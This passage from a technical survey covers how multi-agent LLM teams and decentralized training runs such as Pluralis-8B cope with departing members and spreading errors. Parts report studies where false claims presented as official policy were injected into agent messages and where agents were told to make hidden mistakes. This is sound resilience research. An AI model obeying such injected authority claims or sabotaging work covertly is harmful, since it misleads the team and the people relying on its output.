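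*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) challenges this whole line of work by comparing AgentDropout and four other methods with random pruning of the same amount, on teams of six agents. On average, the methods lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and random pruning lowered it by 0.4. AgentDropout gained 0.5 points, slightly less than the matching random pruning, and only DAGP had a clear advantage. Scores varied by 0.6 to 2.1 points across repeated runs on one benchmark, so many of the reported gains may be noise. All of these tests used small models, with four to eight billion parameters, and stronger models might behave differently.

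Pruning sharply lowered the scores of some teams that had outperformed a single agent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, one team scored 87% and a single agent 83%. When a method called AGP removed 11 of that team's 12 turns, the team's score fell by 17 points. Pruning was often harmless on LiveCodeBench, but the teams there did no better than one agent, so this is weak evidence about whether the remaining agents can replace a useful one. The largest drop came when one method removed a few links, but no agents, at a choke point in a chain of six. Accuracy on school math problems fell from 94% to under 8%.

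The amount of pruning also matters. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) blocked each link in turn to see how much the result depended on it, and trained a program to predict which parts of a team to keep. Removing 20% of the agents and 25% of the links raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 90.7% and saved 25% of the tokens. When they removed 40% of the agents, which would be two agents in a team of five, accuracy fell to 88.7%. The whole decline came from HumanEval, where accuracy dropped from 88.4% to 81.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that programming needs several complementary roles, such as writing code and checking it.

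Pruning also spares the agents whose loss would do the most harm. Li and colleagues always keep the agent that assembles the final answer, and several methods that Zhang and colleagues tested add an extra agent for this purpose in case the original is removed. Lu and colleagues removed from each team the agent whose absence had done the least harm in earlier runs, then tried the smaller team on 200 new tasks. The success rate rose or stayed the same in 12 of 16 teams. On WorkBench, it rose by 3.5 points on average, with 26.5% fewer tokens, but removing several more agents lowered it by 10 to 24 points.

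Pruning removes redundant agents, but a crash can remove any agent, and an attacker may choose the one the team needs most. The pruning results are therefore reassuring about unplanned departures only if most of the agents are redundant, which is likely when one agent could do the task nearly as well alone or when several have the same tools. If the team clearly outperforms a single agent because its members do different things, the losses Lu and colleagues measured are the better guide.

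### Handing a role to another agent

A team can recover from the loss of a specialist if another agent takes over the role, but first it has to notice the loss. PANDA detects crashed agents by pinging them, but an agent that stays and makes mistakes can keep its role for much longer. In PublicAgent, the orchestrator checks the output of each stage. It retries after a temporary failure and returns to an earlier stage if the problem persists. Retrying is enough when an agent can restart, but if an agent leaves permanently, the team needs a rule for when to give up on it and appoint another.

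The substitute also needs the unfinished work. The communicating LiveCodeBench teams kept the current program in a shared file that every agent could read, so a successor could have continued from the last version. In the independent arrangement, each agent had its own file. In Carlini's compiler project, the shared repository kept everything an agent had merged, but not what it was still working on. An agent that crashed before it removed its lock would also have left its task marked as taken. Locks that expire unless their owner renews them avoid this problem.

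A substitute agent needs both the ability and the permission to do the missing agent's job. The LiveCodeBench planner ran on the same model as the coding agent and could already read the program, so it might have needed only permission to edit the code. If every agent has that permission from the start, they may overwrite each other's repairs, as Carlini's agents did, and an agent with more tools can do more damage when it makes a mistake. A team can avoid most of these problems by granting permission only after the coding agent has gone, but the team then depends on whoever grants it.

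Orchestrators are harder to replace in some arrangements than in others. In Lu and colleagues' centralized teams, no worker had all the information, so a successor would need the list of subtasks and everyone's findings. Workers in the hybrid teams received each other's findings and had the same links to each other as workers in a decentralized team. Removing the orchestrator still caused the hybrid teams' largest losses. A hybrid team might keep most of its function if it switched to peer discussion when its orchestrator disappeared, because decentralized, centralized and hybrid teams all succeeded on 42% to 49% of tasks on BrowseComp-Plus.

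Lu and colleagues removed and replaced agents only before the task began, so their results don't include the effects of a handover during the task. In practice, a team would also lose the time before anyone noticed the departure and have to repeat any work the missing agent had not saved.

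## Members leaving while a model is being trained

Networks that train a model over the internet lose members during training, and part of the model may be lost with them. In May and June 2026, the company Pluralis Research and outside contributors trained the language model Pluralis-8B. The run finished even though contributors' machines left it 607 times in 40 days. In an ordinary training run, the first departure would have stopped every machine.

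### Why one departure stops ordinary training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In the simplest parallel method, every machine holds a full copy of the weights, called a replica, and works on different text. Each machine computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on its text. The machines then average their gradients and all apply the same change, so they start the next step with identical weights.

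If one machine's gradient is missing, the others wait, because the average must include a gradient from every machine. Standard training software also fixes the list of machines at the start of the run. The exchange stalls until it times out, and then the whole job ends (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). The only way to recover is to restart from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeat the work done since it was saved.

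Data centers can manage machine failures because one operator owns the machines and keeps spares. Meta's Llama 3 405B, which trained on 16,384 processors, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *Chameleon* (2025) cites about two faults a day for jobs on around 1,000 machines, and each fault could halt training for several hours. Pluralis-8B had only about 60 contributor machines at a time, but on average one left about every 80 minutes.

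One solution, used by an earlier system called Bamboo, is to have each machine also do its neighbor's work so that it can take over at once if the neighbor leaves. According to *Chameleon*, this redundancy nearly doubles the computing and memory a run needs, even when nothing fails.

### Several copies of each stage

A model that is too large for one machine can be split into stages, each with a few consecutive layers. Text passes forward through the stages to produce a prediction. Error signals then pass backward, and each stage uses them to compute its gradients. If each stage runs on only one machine, every machine is as indispensable as the coding agent in Lu and colleagues' teams.

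If several workers run each stage of a model, the others can take over when one leaves. SWARM (Ryabinin et al., 2023) used this approach on unreliable machines and let any worker in one stage pass its results to any worker in the next. Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues built around the same time, uses similar rerouting, mainly to run and fine-tune existing models on volunteers' machines.

Suppose a model has seven stages with r workers each, and each worker is absent 20% of the time, independently of the others. A stage is empty with probability 0.2ʳ, so the probability that at least one stage is empty is

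1 − (1 − 0.2ʳ)⁷.

The table compares this with the same machines arranged as r separate pipelines that can't exchange work. Each pipeline runs only when all seven of its workers are present, which happens 21% of the time.

| Workers per stage | Total workers | Time with some stage empty | Time with no complete pipeline, if pipelines are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 14 | 25% | 62% |
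| 3 | 21 | 5.5% | 49% |
| 6 | 42 | 0.045% | 24% |

A 40-day run would stall for a little over two days with three workers per stage, and for about 26 minutes with six. Most of the benefit comes from letting workers in the same stage replace each other, since six separate pipelines would all be down at the same time for a quarter of the run.

The spare workers also have to be spread evenly across the stages. If one of the 21 workers moves to another stage, so that one stage has two workers and another has four, the share of time with at least one empty stage rises from 5.5% to 7.9%. Contributors who chose their own stages could easily cause such an imbalance, so both Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, and the design in *Go With The Flow* by Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) assign newcomers to stages that are short of capacity.

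A stage is also much more likely to be short of workers than to be empty. With six workers per stage, there is a 52% chance at any moment that at least one stage has three or fewer workers present. The pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so if the workers are equally fast, it would then run at half its full speed or less. All these figures assume that workers are absent independently of one another.

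### Rerouting around a dead worker

In SWARM, a worker that gets no response from the next stage within a set time sends its results to another worker in that stage. This handles a crash on the forward pass, but the backward pass has to return through the same workers the forward pass used. According to Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, if one of them has crashed, SWARM has to recompute the entire pipeline for that piece of work.

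The GWTF system gives each microbatch (a small portion of the training data) a list of the workers it has visited. If a worker crashes during the backward pass, GWTF finds the last live worker before the gap and the first live worker after it, then connects them through a worker with spare capacity.

GWTF also chooses its routes more carefully than SWARM, in which each worker picks its own next step greedily. The cost of sending a microbatch between workers i and j is

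d(i, j) = (cᵢ + cⱼ)/2 + (λᵢⱼ + λⱼᵢ)/2 + 2 × size/(βᵢⱼ + βⱼᵢ),

where c is a worker's computing time, λ the network delay, size the amount of data and β the bandwidth. The formula averages the two directions because each link carries data both ways. Minimizing the total cost over the whole network would require every worker to know about all the others. GWTF's workers instead reduce the largest cost between any two workers, which they can do with local information. In tests with models of 300 million and 7 billion parameters, GWTF cut training time by up to 45% compared with SWARM, according to the paper's abstract, though its introduction gives 40%.

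In Agora, separate programs called trainers route microbatches between workers. Trainers hold no weights and need no graphics processor. A trainer sends a microbatch to a worker in the first stage, saves the result it gets back and sends that result to a worker in the next stage. Workers keep nothing from a microbatch between the forward and backward passes. If a worker disappears before the backward pass, the trainer can send the saved input to another worker in the same stage, which recomputes the missing results. Each trainer handles one microbatch at a time, so losing a trainer should interrupt only that microbatch.

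Agora's trainers find workers through a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the members. Each worker renews its entry every 30 seconds, and the entry expires if the worker stops renewing it. This detects departures without the pings that PANDA uses, but a trainer may send some work to a dead worker before the entry expires. The trainer then retries with another worker and temporarily avoids the one that failed.

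### Local steps and infrequent averaging

Rerouting keeps data moving between stages, but the replicas must also combine their training updates. If they averaged gradients at every step, one missing replica would again stop the rest. Instead, they can train separately and average their weights occasionally, as INTELLECT-1's sites did. Weights change slowly, so a slightly old copy is still useful, whereas a gradient is meaningful only for the step that produced it.

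DiLoCo, a method from Google, works this way with groups of processors called learners, each of which has the whole model. All M learners start from shared weights Θ. After a fixed number of local steps, learner m has weights θₘ, and the method averages the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(Θ − θₘ).

A second optimizer, a rule that turns gradients into weight changes, uses Δ to update Θ. The original method communicated far less than averaging at every step, but it still had to wait for every learner.

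Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the wait for every learner to report. A central program, the syncer, combines updates once a minimum number of learners have reported, while the others continue training. The syncer weights each update by the square of the number of tokens processed, divided by the number of steps. A learner that took the usual number of steps but processed half as many tokens, perhaps because some of its chips had failed, gets a quarter of the usual weight.

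To test the method, Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the cluster's time went into useful training.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that can't shrink | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One group that continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
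| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips coped with failures as well as one group of 150,000, because each failure interrupted only an eighth of the cluster. Douillard and colleagues also trained models with five billion parameters on real hardware while simulating the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. Model quality was about the same with eight learners as with a single group that could shrink when chips failed. The eight learners averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the single group.

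However, not waiting at all lowered the model's score. In a smaller test with eight learners of different speeds, the syncer combined updates as soon as one learner had reported. This wasted no time, but the vision score was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight. Adding a short grace period raised the score to 37.0 without slowing the learners, because they were busy during that time anyway.

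Each of these learners needs enough hardware for the whole model, which rules out someone with a single graphics processor. Agora applies the same principle within each stage. Its workers take their own training steps and average a different 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. Training continues during the averaging.

A worker's weights may change before the group average comes back, so Agora adds a correction to them instead of replacing them. Suppose a weight is 1.00 when a round starts, and local training moves it to 1.03 before the group average of 1.10 arrives. Replacing the weight with 1.10 would erase the worker's own progress. Agora instead adds 0.10, the difference between the average and the starting value, which gives 1.13.

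The replicas of a stage are therefore no longer identical, which complicates rerouting. If the worker that handled the forward pass doesn't also handle the backward pass, its replacement computes the gradient from slightly different weights. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, training loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps when trainers chose the worker for each backward pass afresh than when they returned to the original worker. For this reason, Agora's trainers use a substitute only when the original worker is unavailable.

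Drift between replicas also limits how many replicas a stage can usefully have. The last stage of Pluralis-8B's pipeline was the slowest, but Avraham and colleagues left it at 16 workers because they expected the harm from additional drift to outweigh the extra speed.

### Bringing newcomers up to date

A new worker has to download its stage's weights, and by the time it has done so over a home connection, the other workers have updated theirs. If it joined the averaging immediately, its old weights would pull the average back toward an earlier state of the model.

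Agora usually puts such a worker through two phases. For the first 400 steps, long enough for every weight to go through one averaging round, the worker receives the averages but contributes nothing to them and processes no training data. For the next 100 steps, it also processes training data, which brings its optimizer's running statistics up to date, but its weights still don't count in the average. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss or the gradients when workers finished these phases.

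At about 50 seconds a step, the two catch-up phases take nearly seven hours. The run's figures imply that a contributor's machine stayed about three days on average, so catching up took almost a tenth of that time. Under these rules, a network whose members left after a few hours would gain little from them.

Learners that join Decoupled DiLoCo catch up faster, but they have better connections. A returning learner copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, stores the syncer's updates that arrive during the transfer, and then applies them in order. The other learners keep training in the meantime, and the returning learner's state is at most 24 steps old when it rejoins.

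### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters split across seven stages and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Over the 40 days of training, 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards, joined 669 times. The operator allowed about 60 to take part at a time. It ran the first and last stages itself, with 8 and 16 workers respectively, and kept four of its own workers in each of the five middle stages, alongside about twelve from contributors.

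The run processed a steady 170,000 tokens per second, apart from two temporary drops. One came after a single middle stage lost a large amount of computing power, and the other came after the number of trainers fell. Per unit of theoretical computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a data-center run of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

Fault tolerance accounted for part of the missing 37%. The operator gave the middle stages more capacity than they needed so that departures would not slow the pipeline. The graphics processors in those stages were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, compared with more than 80% in the first and last stages.

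The steady speed also depended on a queue of replacements. Contributors sent more than 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of those addresses were never admitted, mostly because the run was full. When a machine left, another was usually ready to take its place, but a less popular run with the same software would have shrunk as machines left.

Avraham and colleagues compared the Pluralis-8B run with a reference run on a reliable cluster, using the same compression and averaging, to see how departures affected learning. The reference run had a slightly lower loss, and the Pluralis-8B loss curve was more jagged early on. Near step 40,000 of Pluralis-8B's 60,000 steps, many contributors left at once, which disturbed the loss. The loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention, but the reference run had ended after 27,000 steps, so the comparison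 can't show whether these departures set the model back.

### Members that stay but miss the averaging

When a worker leaves, it soon drops out of the directory, and the others stop waiting for it. A worker that stays but keeps failing to complete its part of the averaging can do more harm. Avraham and colleagues examined both problems using one-billion-parameter models split into four stages.

To test departures, the researchers cut each middle stage from 16 workers to 8 and then added slower ones. About 87 workers joined and 87 left during the test. The loss generally stayed close to that of a run without churn, even when the fastest workers in a stage processed ten times as much data as the slowest. Learning slowed temporarily when they added 36 workers with poor connections, 7 of which shut themselves down after repeated failures.

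In the other experiment, the researchers made workers fail at averaging increasingly often, until some failed in every round but stayed in the run. Learning slowed markedly while participation, the share of expected workers that completed a round, was below about 85%. In a stage of 16 workers, participation is 87.5% with two missing and 81% with three. By step 14,000, the researchers had removed the last faulty workers and participation was back at 100%. The loss then fell from 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the test.

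The 85% figure is a rough guide because it comes from a single run in which the kind and frequency of failures changed. It led to a rule for Pluralis-8B that any worker failing in two of three consecutive averaging rounds shuts itself down and has to rejoin as a newcomer. This turns a persistent fault into a departure, which the network handles better.

The public run stayed well above the threshold. In the middle stage that Avraham and colleagues examined most closely, an average of 99% to 100% of the weights due for averaging arrived in each round. The replicas drifted further apart around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, when more of the averaging failed, but the next successful rounds brought them back together. These measurements come only from the operator's machines, and contributors' replicas probably drifted more.

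### When a stage loses every copy

Rerouting and averaging work only if at least one copy of each stage survives. If the last worker in a stage leaves for good, its layers are lost, and the other stages can't train without them. The usual solution is to restore them from a checkpoint. Agora saves one every 500 steps, so restoring a lost stage could undo up to seven hours of its training.

*All is Not Lost* by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) proposes CheckFree, a method that recovers without checkpoints by replacing a lost stage with a weighted average of the stages on either side. The first and last stages each have only one neighbor, so an extended version, CheckFree+, runs the stages out of their usual order during training. This trains the neighbors to behave like the end stages, so a copy of a neighbor can replace a lost end stage. The layers that convert text into numbers and back have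 no close equivalent, so CheckFree+ keeps spare copies of them in the neighboring stages.

CheckFree avoids storing the whole model, but the rebuilt stage only approximates the lost one, and further training presumably has to repair the difference. It also works only if the neighboring stages are still running. If each stage has several workers, CheckFree would make sense as a last resort when all of a stage's workers have failed.

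Pluralis-8B didn't test what happens when a stage has no workers. The operator ran four workers of its own in each middle stage, so no stage would have been empty even if every contributor had left. The run is good evidence that a network with a stable core of workers can keep training while contributors constantly join and leave, but weaker evidence that it could do so without that core.

### What still depends on the operator

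Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Of the four ways a network can be decentralized, Pluralis-8B was most decentralized in computation, but its computation was decentralized only in the middle stages. The table lists the main central parts and what the design implies would happen without them.

| Part | Role | Effect of losing it |
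|---|---|---|
| First and last stages | Hold the layers at either end of the model | Training stops if either stage loses all its workers |
| Reducers | Compute the averages within each stage | Weights go unaveraged and replicas drift apart |
| Checkpoint store | Supplies weights to new contributors | Contributors can't join |
| Authorizer | Admits members and renews their credentials | No one can join, and existing credentials expire |

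The operator used only its own machines as reducers because a reducer's failure affects the whole stage. If an ordinary worker drops out of a round, the reducer averages the weights it received. If a reducer drops out, every worker keeps its own values for that reducer's share of the weights. When the researchers shut down four of the twelve workers in one stage during averaging in a test, the following rounds were normal, so brief failures of this kind are tolerable.

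The Authorizer is a single service that checks each newcomer's hardware, connection and software, partly to keep out malicious contributors. It assigns the newcomer to a stage and limits how many newcomers can join at once, because each arrival disturbs the shared directory. It then issues a signed credential. Members check each other's credentials directly, so the Authorizer could go down briefly without interrupting training.

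A long outage would be more serious. At first, contributors would leave at the usual rate of about 17 a day, and no one would replace them. Their credentials are also short-lived, so those who wanted to stay would eventually be unable to prove their membership to the others. Agora could then continue only on machines that still had valid credentials.

Other designs have different central parts. GWTF's members elect a leader to place newcomers, so they could presumably elect another if the first failed. Decoupled DiLoCo depends on its syncer, which Douillard and colleagues divide among several machines. They run it on ordinary processors because these are more reliable than the chips that do the training. Learners never wait for the syncer, so they could keep training if it stopped, but each would train a separate model until the syncer came back.

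## How one agent's error spreads to others

When a machine leaves a training run, the others stop sending it work and carry on. But they keep using the output of an agent that stays and makes mistakes. The third premise of the argument for resilience is that faults don't spread.

Before language-model agents existed, research on robot swarms had found that a partly failed robot can do more harm than one that fails completely. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Bjerknes and Winfield made some robots fail on purpose in a swarm that had to stay together while moving toward a beacon. A robot that failed completely did little harm, because the others treated it as an obstacle and went around it. But when a robot's motors failed while its signals still worked, its neighbors treated it as a working member and stayed close to it, so it could hold back the whole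 swarm.

With partial failures like this, Bjerknes and Winfield found that reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew, because each added robot could become an anchor. If each robot has a 1% chance of losing its motors during a mission, the chance that at least one does is about 10% in a swarm of 10 and 63% in a swarm of 100. One remedy is to turn a partial failure into a complete one, as in Pluralis-8B, where workers had to shut down after repeatedly missing the averaging.

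Language-model agents can fail in the same partial way. The forecasting agent that misread its chart still sent a forecast, and the purchasing agent acted on it. Agents read each other's messages before writing their own, so a mistake can pass through several agents and look better supported at each step.

### A model of spreading errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model of epidemics to teams of language-model agents. It follows one false claim. An agent has adopted the claim if it states it as true or relies on it in its work, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, then after one more round of messages it is

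sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent with the error passes it to a given reader in one round. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. The first term covers agents that keep the error, and the second covers those that pick it up from at least one neighbor.

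While few agents have the error, its reach changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. The error therefore grows at first if

βρ > δ.

The eigenvalue ρ is the factor by which copies of a message would multiply at each step if every agent passed on everything it received. In a complete graph of five agents, each copy becomes four at every step, so ρ is 4. In a star with one hub and four workers, the hub sends four copies, but each worker sends only one, back to the hub. One copy therefore becomes four in two steps, so ρ is √4, or 2.

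The table applies the condition to five agents that each have a 20% chance per round of correcting the error.

| Layout | ρ | Transmission rate above which the error grows | Growth factor per round if transmission is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | None | 0.80 |
| Star | 2 | 10% | 0.96 |
| Complete graph | 4 | 5% | 1.12 |

At a transmission rate of 8%, the same error would die out in the star and spread in the complete graph.

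The condition breaks down for the chain. The chain's eigenvalue is zero because no message returns to an agent that has already passed it on, so the formula predicts that an error will always fade. But the error can still reach every agent once on its way down. When Xie and colleagues tested a one-way chain of five agents, a planted message reached 92% of them. The eigenvalue describes behavior over many rounds, and in a small team one pass can be enough for an error to reach most agents. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic for early analysis and don't claim that it predicts the risk in a real deployment.

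### How readily agents repeat each other

To estimate the two rates, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in one of five agents and counted how many repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials with each layout.

| Layout | Transmission rate | Correction rate | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| One-way chain | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 85% | 2% | 82% |
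| Complete graph | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

Agents in the complete graph were much less likely to repeat the codeword after reading it from any one neighbor, perhaps because they had more messages to read. But each agent had four neighbors, and if all four had the codeword, its chance of picking it up in one round was 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%.

The correction rates are so low that an error would grow in any layout with return links. The low rates may reflect the codeword more than the agents, because a random string is neither true nor false and agents have no reason to correct it. The close match between model and data is weak evidence for the model, since the researchers fitted two rates to only four points per layout. When they fitted the model to logs of teams that had received false instructions, its typical error was about 17 percentage points, up from between 3 and 7.

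Xie and colleagues tested a more realistic mistake by giving one agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tracked the notice through teams built with six common software frameworks. Every agent ended up relying on it in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Several teams had a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread. However, the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents tend to trust, so an error in an ordinary message might not spread as far.

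The wording of a claim can matter more than the network's topology. When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into messages as plain statements, the final result was wrong in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting. When they presented the claims as company policy or as an administrator's decision, it was wrong in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. These were deliberate attacks, but an honest mistake in an official-looking report would have the same apparent authority. Teams with the same topology can also differ greatly in how well they contain an error. CrewAI and LangGraph both arrange their agents in a star, but agents in CrewAI, the sixth framework, adopted the official-looking claims in only 32% to 52% of runs, while those in LangGraph adopted them in every run.

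An error also leaves more work to redo the longer it goes uncorrected. In one test, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when they were corrected at the second step, and 3.9 when they were corrected at the sixth. This count would rise with delay even if the agents accepted the correction immediately, so it does not measure "consensus inertia", the growing resistance to correction that Xie and colleagues infer from it.

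### Mistaken workers and mistaken supervisors

Early evidence favored teams with a supervisor. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent faulty in each of six systems without telling the other agents. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. The researchers either rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in each message.

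With one faulty agent, average scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, where some agents discuss a problem and another makes the final decision. They fell by 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents talk to each other as equals, and by 23.7 points in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. Teams without a faulty agent had outscored a single agent by about 5 points, so one faulty agent could cancel the benefit of using a team.

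The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors, but hierarchy may not be the only reason for it. In MAD, one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate the same question before a judge decides, so if one debater is wrong, the judge still sees the other's answer. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent did the same job. Huang and colleagues also attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. If that is right, a supervisor with only one worker per subtask would help much less.

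The mix of tasks may also have widened the gap. Faulty agents lowered performance by 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in math, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. One linear and one flat system did only programming, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

A few injected errors even improved results. MAD's score for judging texts with GPT-3.5 rose by as much as 12.1%, perhaps because a visible mistake made the other agents examine the question more carefully. Mistakes in meaning did more damage than mistakes in form, such as invalid code. This fits the general difficulty of dealing with silent errors. More capable models were no safer. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions, the average loss was 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o more reliably followed the instruction to make hidden mistakes.

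In all these tests, the faulty agent was a worker, and the judge or critic at the top of the hierarchical systems worked correctly. Xie and colleagues tested a faulty supervisor in two frameworks.

| Framework | Infection rate, error starts with the supervisor | Infection rate, error starts with a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

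The two results are consistent because messages sent up a hierarchy have different effects from messages sent down it. A supervisor can compare a worker's report with other reports or leave it out, but the supervisor's instructions go to all the workers, who usually follow them.

Suppose a supervisor has four workers who communicate only through it, an arrangement called a star. A worker adopts the supervisor's error 90% of the time, and the supervisor adopts a worker's error 10% of the time. An error by the supervisor then affects 4.6 of the five agents on average, counting the supervisor. An error by a worker affects 1.4, because it reaches the other workers only if the supervisor adopts it first. If all five agents are equally likely to make the first mistake, it affects two agents on average, but the one mistake in five that starts with the supervisor affects nearly everyone. Similarly,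 when an agent leaves a star, the loss affects more agents if it was the supervisor than if it was a worker.

The spread model underestimates this difference because it uses one transmission rate for every link. In a star of four agents, the team size in these tests, the model gives an error at the hub an initial advantage of √3 (about 1.7) over an error in a worker, but the measured ratios are several times larger. A better model would use separate rates for instructions and reports.

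### The 17-fold figure for error amplification

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for teams whose agents work independently and 4.4 for teams with a central orchestrator. These widely quoted figures suggest that teams of agents multiply errors and that an orchestrator limits the damage. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent failed on 53.4% of the study's tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have only 1.9 times its failure rate.

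An earlier version of their paper, which covered 180 configurations, made this misreading easy by defining amplification as the team's failure probability relative to a single agent's. The current version covers 260 configurations and keeps the two numbers, but describes them as trace-level amplification. They come from analyzing the traces, the records of what the agents wrote while working. A separate measure covers the tasks themselves. The table compares the trace figures with relative failure rates calculated from the published success rates.

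| Arrangement | Trace-level error amplification | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 |

When measured by results, independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other arrangements failed about equally often. Trace-level amplification was also a poor predictor of success, with no significant effect of its own once Kim and colleagues controlled for the task, the model and the other features of the team.

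The figure of 17.2 reflects the absence of correction, since the aggregator doesn't compare the independent agents' results. It isn't evidence of contagion, because these agents never read each other's messages and so can't spread errors to one another.

Teams that exchanged messages corrected some of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. All four types have amplification above 1, but the first three can still make fewer errors than a single agent if they make more mistakes along the way and catch most of them before the final answer. Centralized teams omitted needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams.

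More communication didn't always help. Rounding and unit errors built up more often in hybrid teams, which have the most kinds of link between agents, than in centralized or decentralized teams (26.4% of cases against 18.3%). Hybrid teams also had the most coordination failures (12.4%), such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Correcting errors added turns too. A centralized team took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent but succeeded about as often.

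### When more links help

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, found that teams with more agents and more links kept more of their accuracy when agents sometimes gave random answers. This contradicts the spread model, which implies that every additional link makes errors more dangerous. The researchers built 30 teams with randomly chosen links, asked them for legal chess moves and had the agents discuss their answers over several rounds. In each round, every agent had the same chance of giving a random answer in place of its own.

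Zhou and colleagues measured resilience as

R = (1/F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

where F(p) is the team's accuracy when each agent gives random answers with probability p. A team whose accuracy isn't affected scores 1, and one whose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero scores 0.5. Dividing by F(0) can flatter weak teams. A team that is always right 30% of the time scores 1, while one that declines steadily from 90% to 30% scores only 0.67, although it is never the worse of the two.

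The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about the error and how agents respond to it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, failures are independent and last one round. Two random answers seldom agree, so they don't reinforce each other, and an agent that failed in one round may recover in the next by reading its neighbors' answers. The final answer also draws on every agent. In the spread model, a single persistent claim passes from agent to agent, and an agent can adopt it after one exposure. The model leaves out the benefit that Zhou and colleagues found, because its correction rate is constant and neighbors with the right answer don't make an agent more likely to abandon a wrong one.

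Whether an agent adopts another's error depends heavily on how it responds to the messages it reads. Suppose it reads several messages, each with an independent 20% chance of containing the same error. The agent might follow the majority, or it might adopt the error if even one message contains it.

| Messages read | Chance of error if the agent follows the majority | Chance of error if one wrong message is enough |
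|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |
| 9 | 2% | 87% |

More links make the first agent safer but the second less safe. How the team divides its work largely determines which of the two an agent resembles. If all the agents answer the same question, they can check a wrong answer against correct ones. If each agent does a different part, the others usually have nothing to compare its message with. The purchasing agent had no forecast of its own, so one wrong forecast was enough to mislead it. Dividing work among specialists thus exposes a team to the spread of errors as well as to the loss of skills that no other agent has. Even when agents can compare answers, though, they can't detect a mistake that they all make from the start.

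An agent's instructions also affect how it responds to its neighbors. Zhou and colleagues collected cases in which neighbors had corrected an agent and cases in which they had talked it out of a right answer. A stronger model then used both to rewrite the agent's instructions, to teach it when to trust its neighbors. In an example with the same agents and links, better instructions clearly raised resilience. So did rearranging the links from a centralized layout into a hierarchical one without adding any.

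### Checks that contain errors

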